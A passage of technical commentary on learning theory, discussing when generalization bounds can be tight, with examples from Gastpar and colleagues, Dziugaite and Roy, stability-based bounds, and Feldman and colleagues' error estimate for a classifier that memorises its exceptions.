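The theorems also depend on a demanding setting, in which no algorithm could learn all the distributions under consideration. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that others may reject this setting as a description of practice, or may dispute which published bounds the theorems cover. One could also argue that a bound need not be tight for every distribution, since researchers can check it against fresh data in the cases they care about. I find this argument convincing when the bound is used for certification, but weaker when it is meant to explain why learning works, because the check then supplies the information that the theory was supposed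 to provide.

Gastpar and colleagues want authors to state the distributions or algorithms for which a bound should be tight. For example, the 2017 bound of Dziugaite and Roy seems to rely on gradient descent finding a flat minimum near its starting point, which is not obviously true for other tasks. They also say that tight information-theoretic bounds tend not to show which property of the data and algorithm made learning succeed, so these bounds are about as useful as a validation set.

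The follow-up paper *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that algorithms whose loss is sufficiently stable do have tight bounds. According to Feldman and colleagues, one such result covers algorithms whose output changes little when a block of k examples is deleted. The researcher trains on the remaining examples, tests on the block, and uses the test error as an estimate for the hypothesis trained on all the data. Parity learners fail this stability condition badly, which is also why holding out data ruined their accuracy.

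Feldman and colleagues found another favourable case, a classifier that memorises its exceptions. A base classifier makes some training errors, and the final predictor stores the correct answers for those examples. Its training error is therefore always zero, whatever its true error. They instead estimate the true error by counting the base classifier's errors on examples that occur exactly once in the sample. If it errs on 120 of 1,000 examples and 90 of these are unique, the estimate is 9.0%. The errors on repeated examples indicate how often a new example will be one that the predictor has already stored. The estimate is accurate if the base classifier comes from a class whose VC dimension is small compared with the sample. It can be inaccurate if the base classifier's training error is merely close to its true error. In one of their constructions that condition holds and the memorising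 predictor never errs, but the estimate can still be about 37%.
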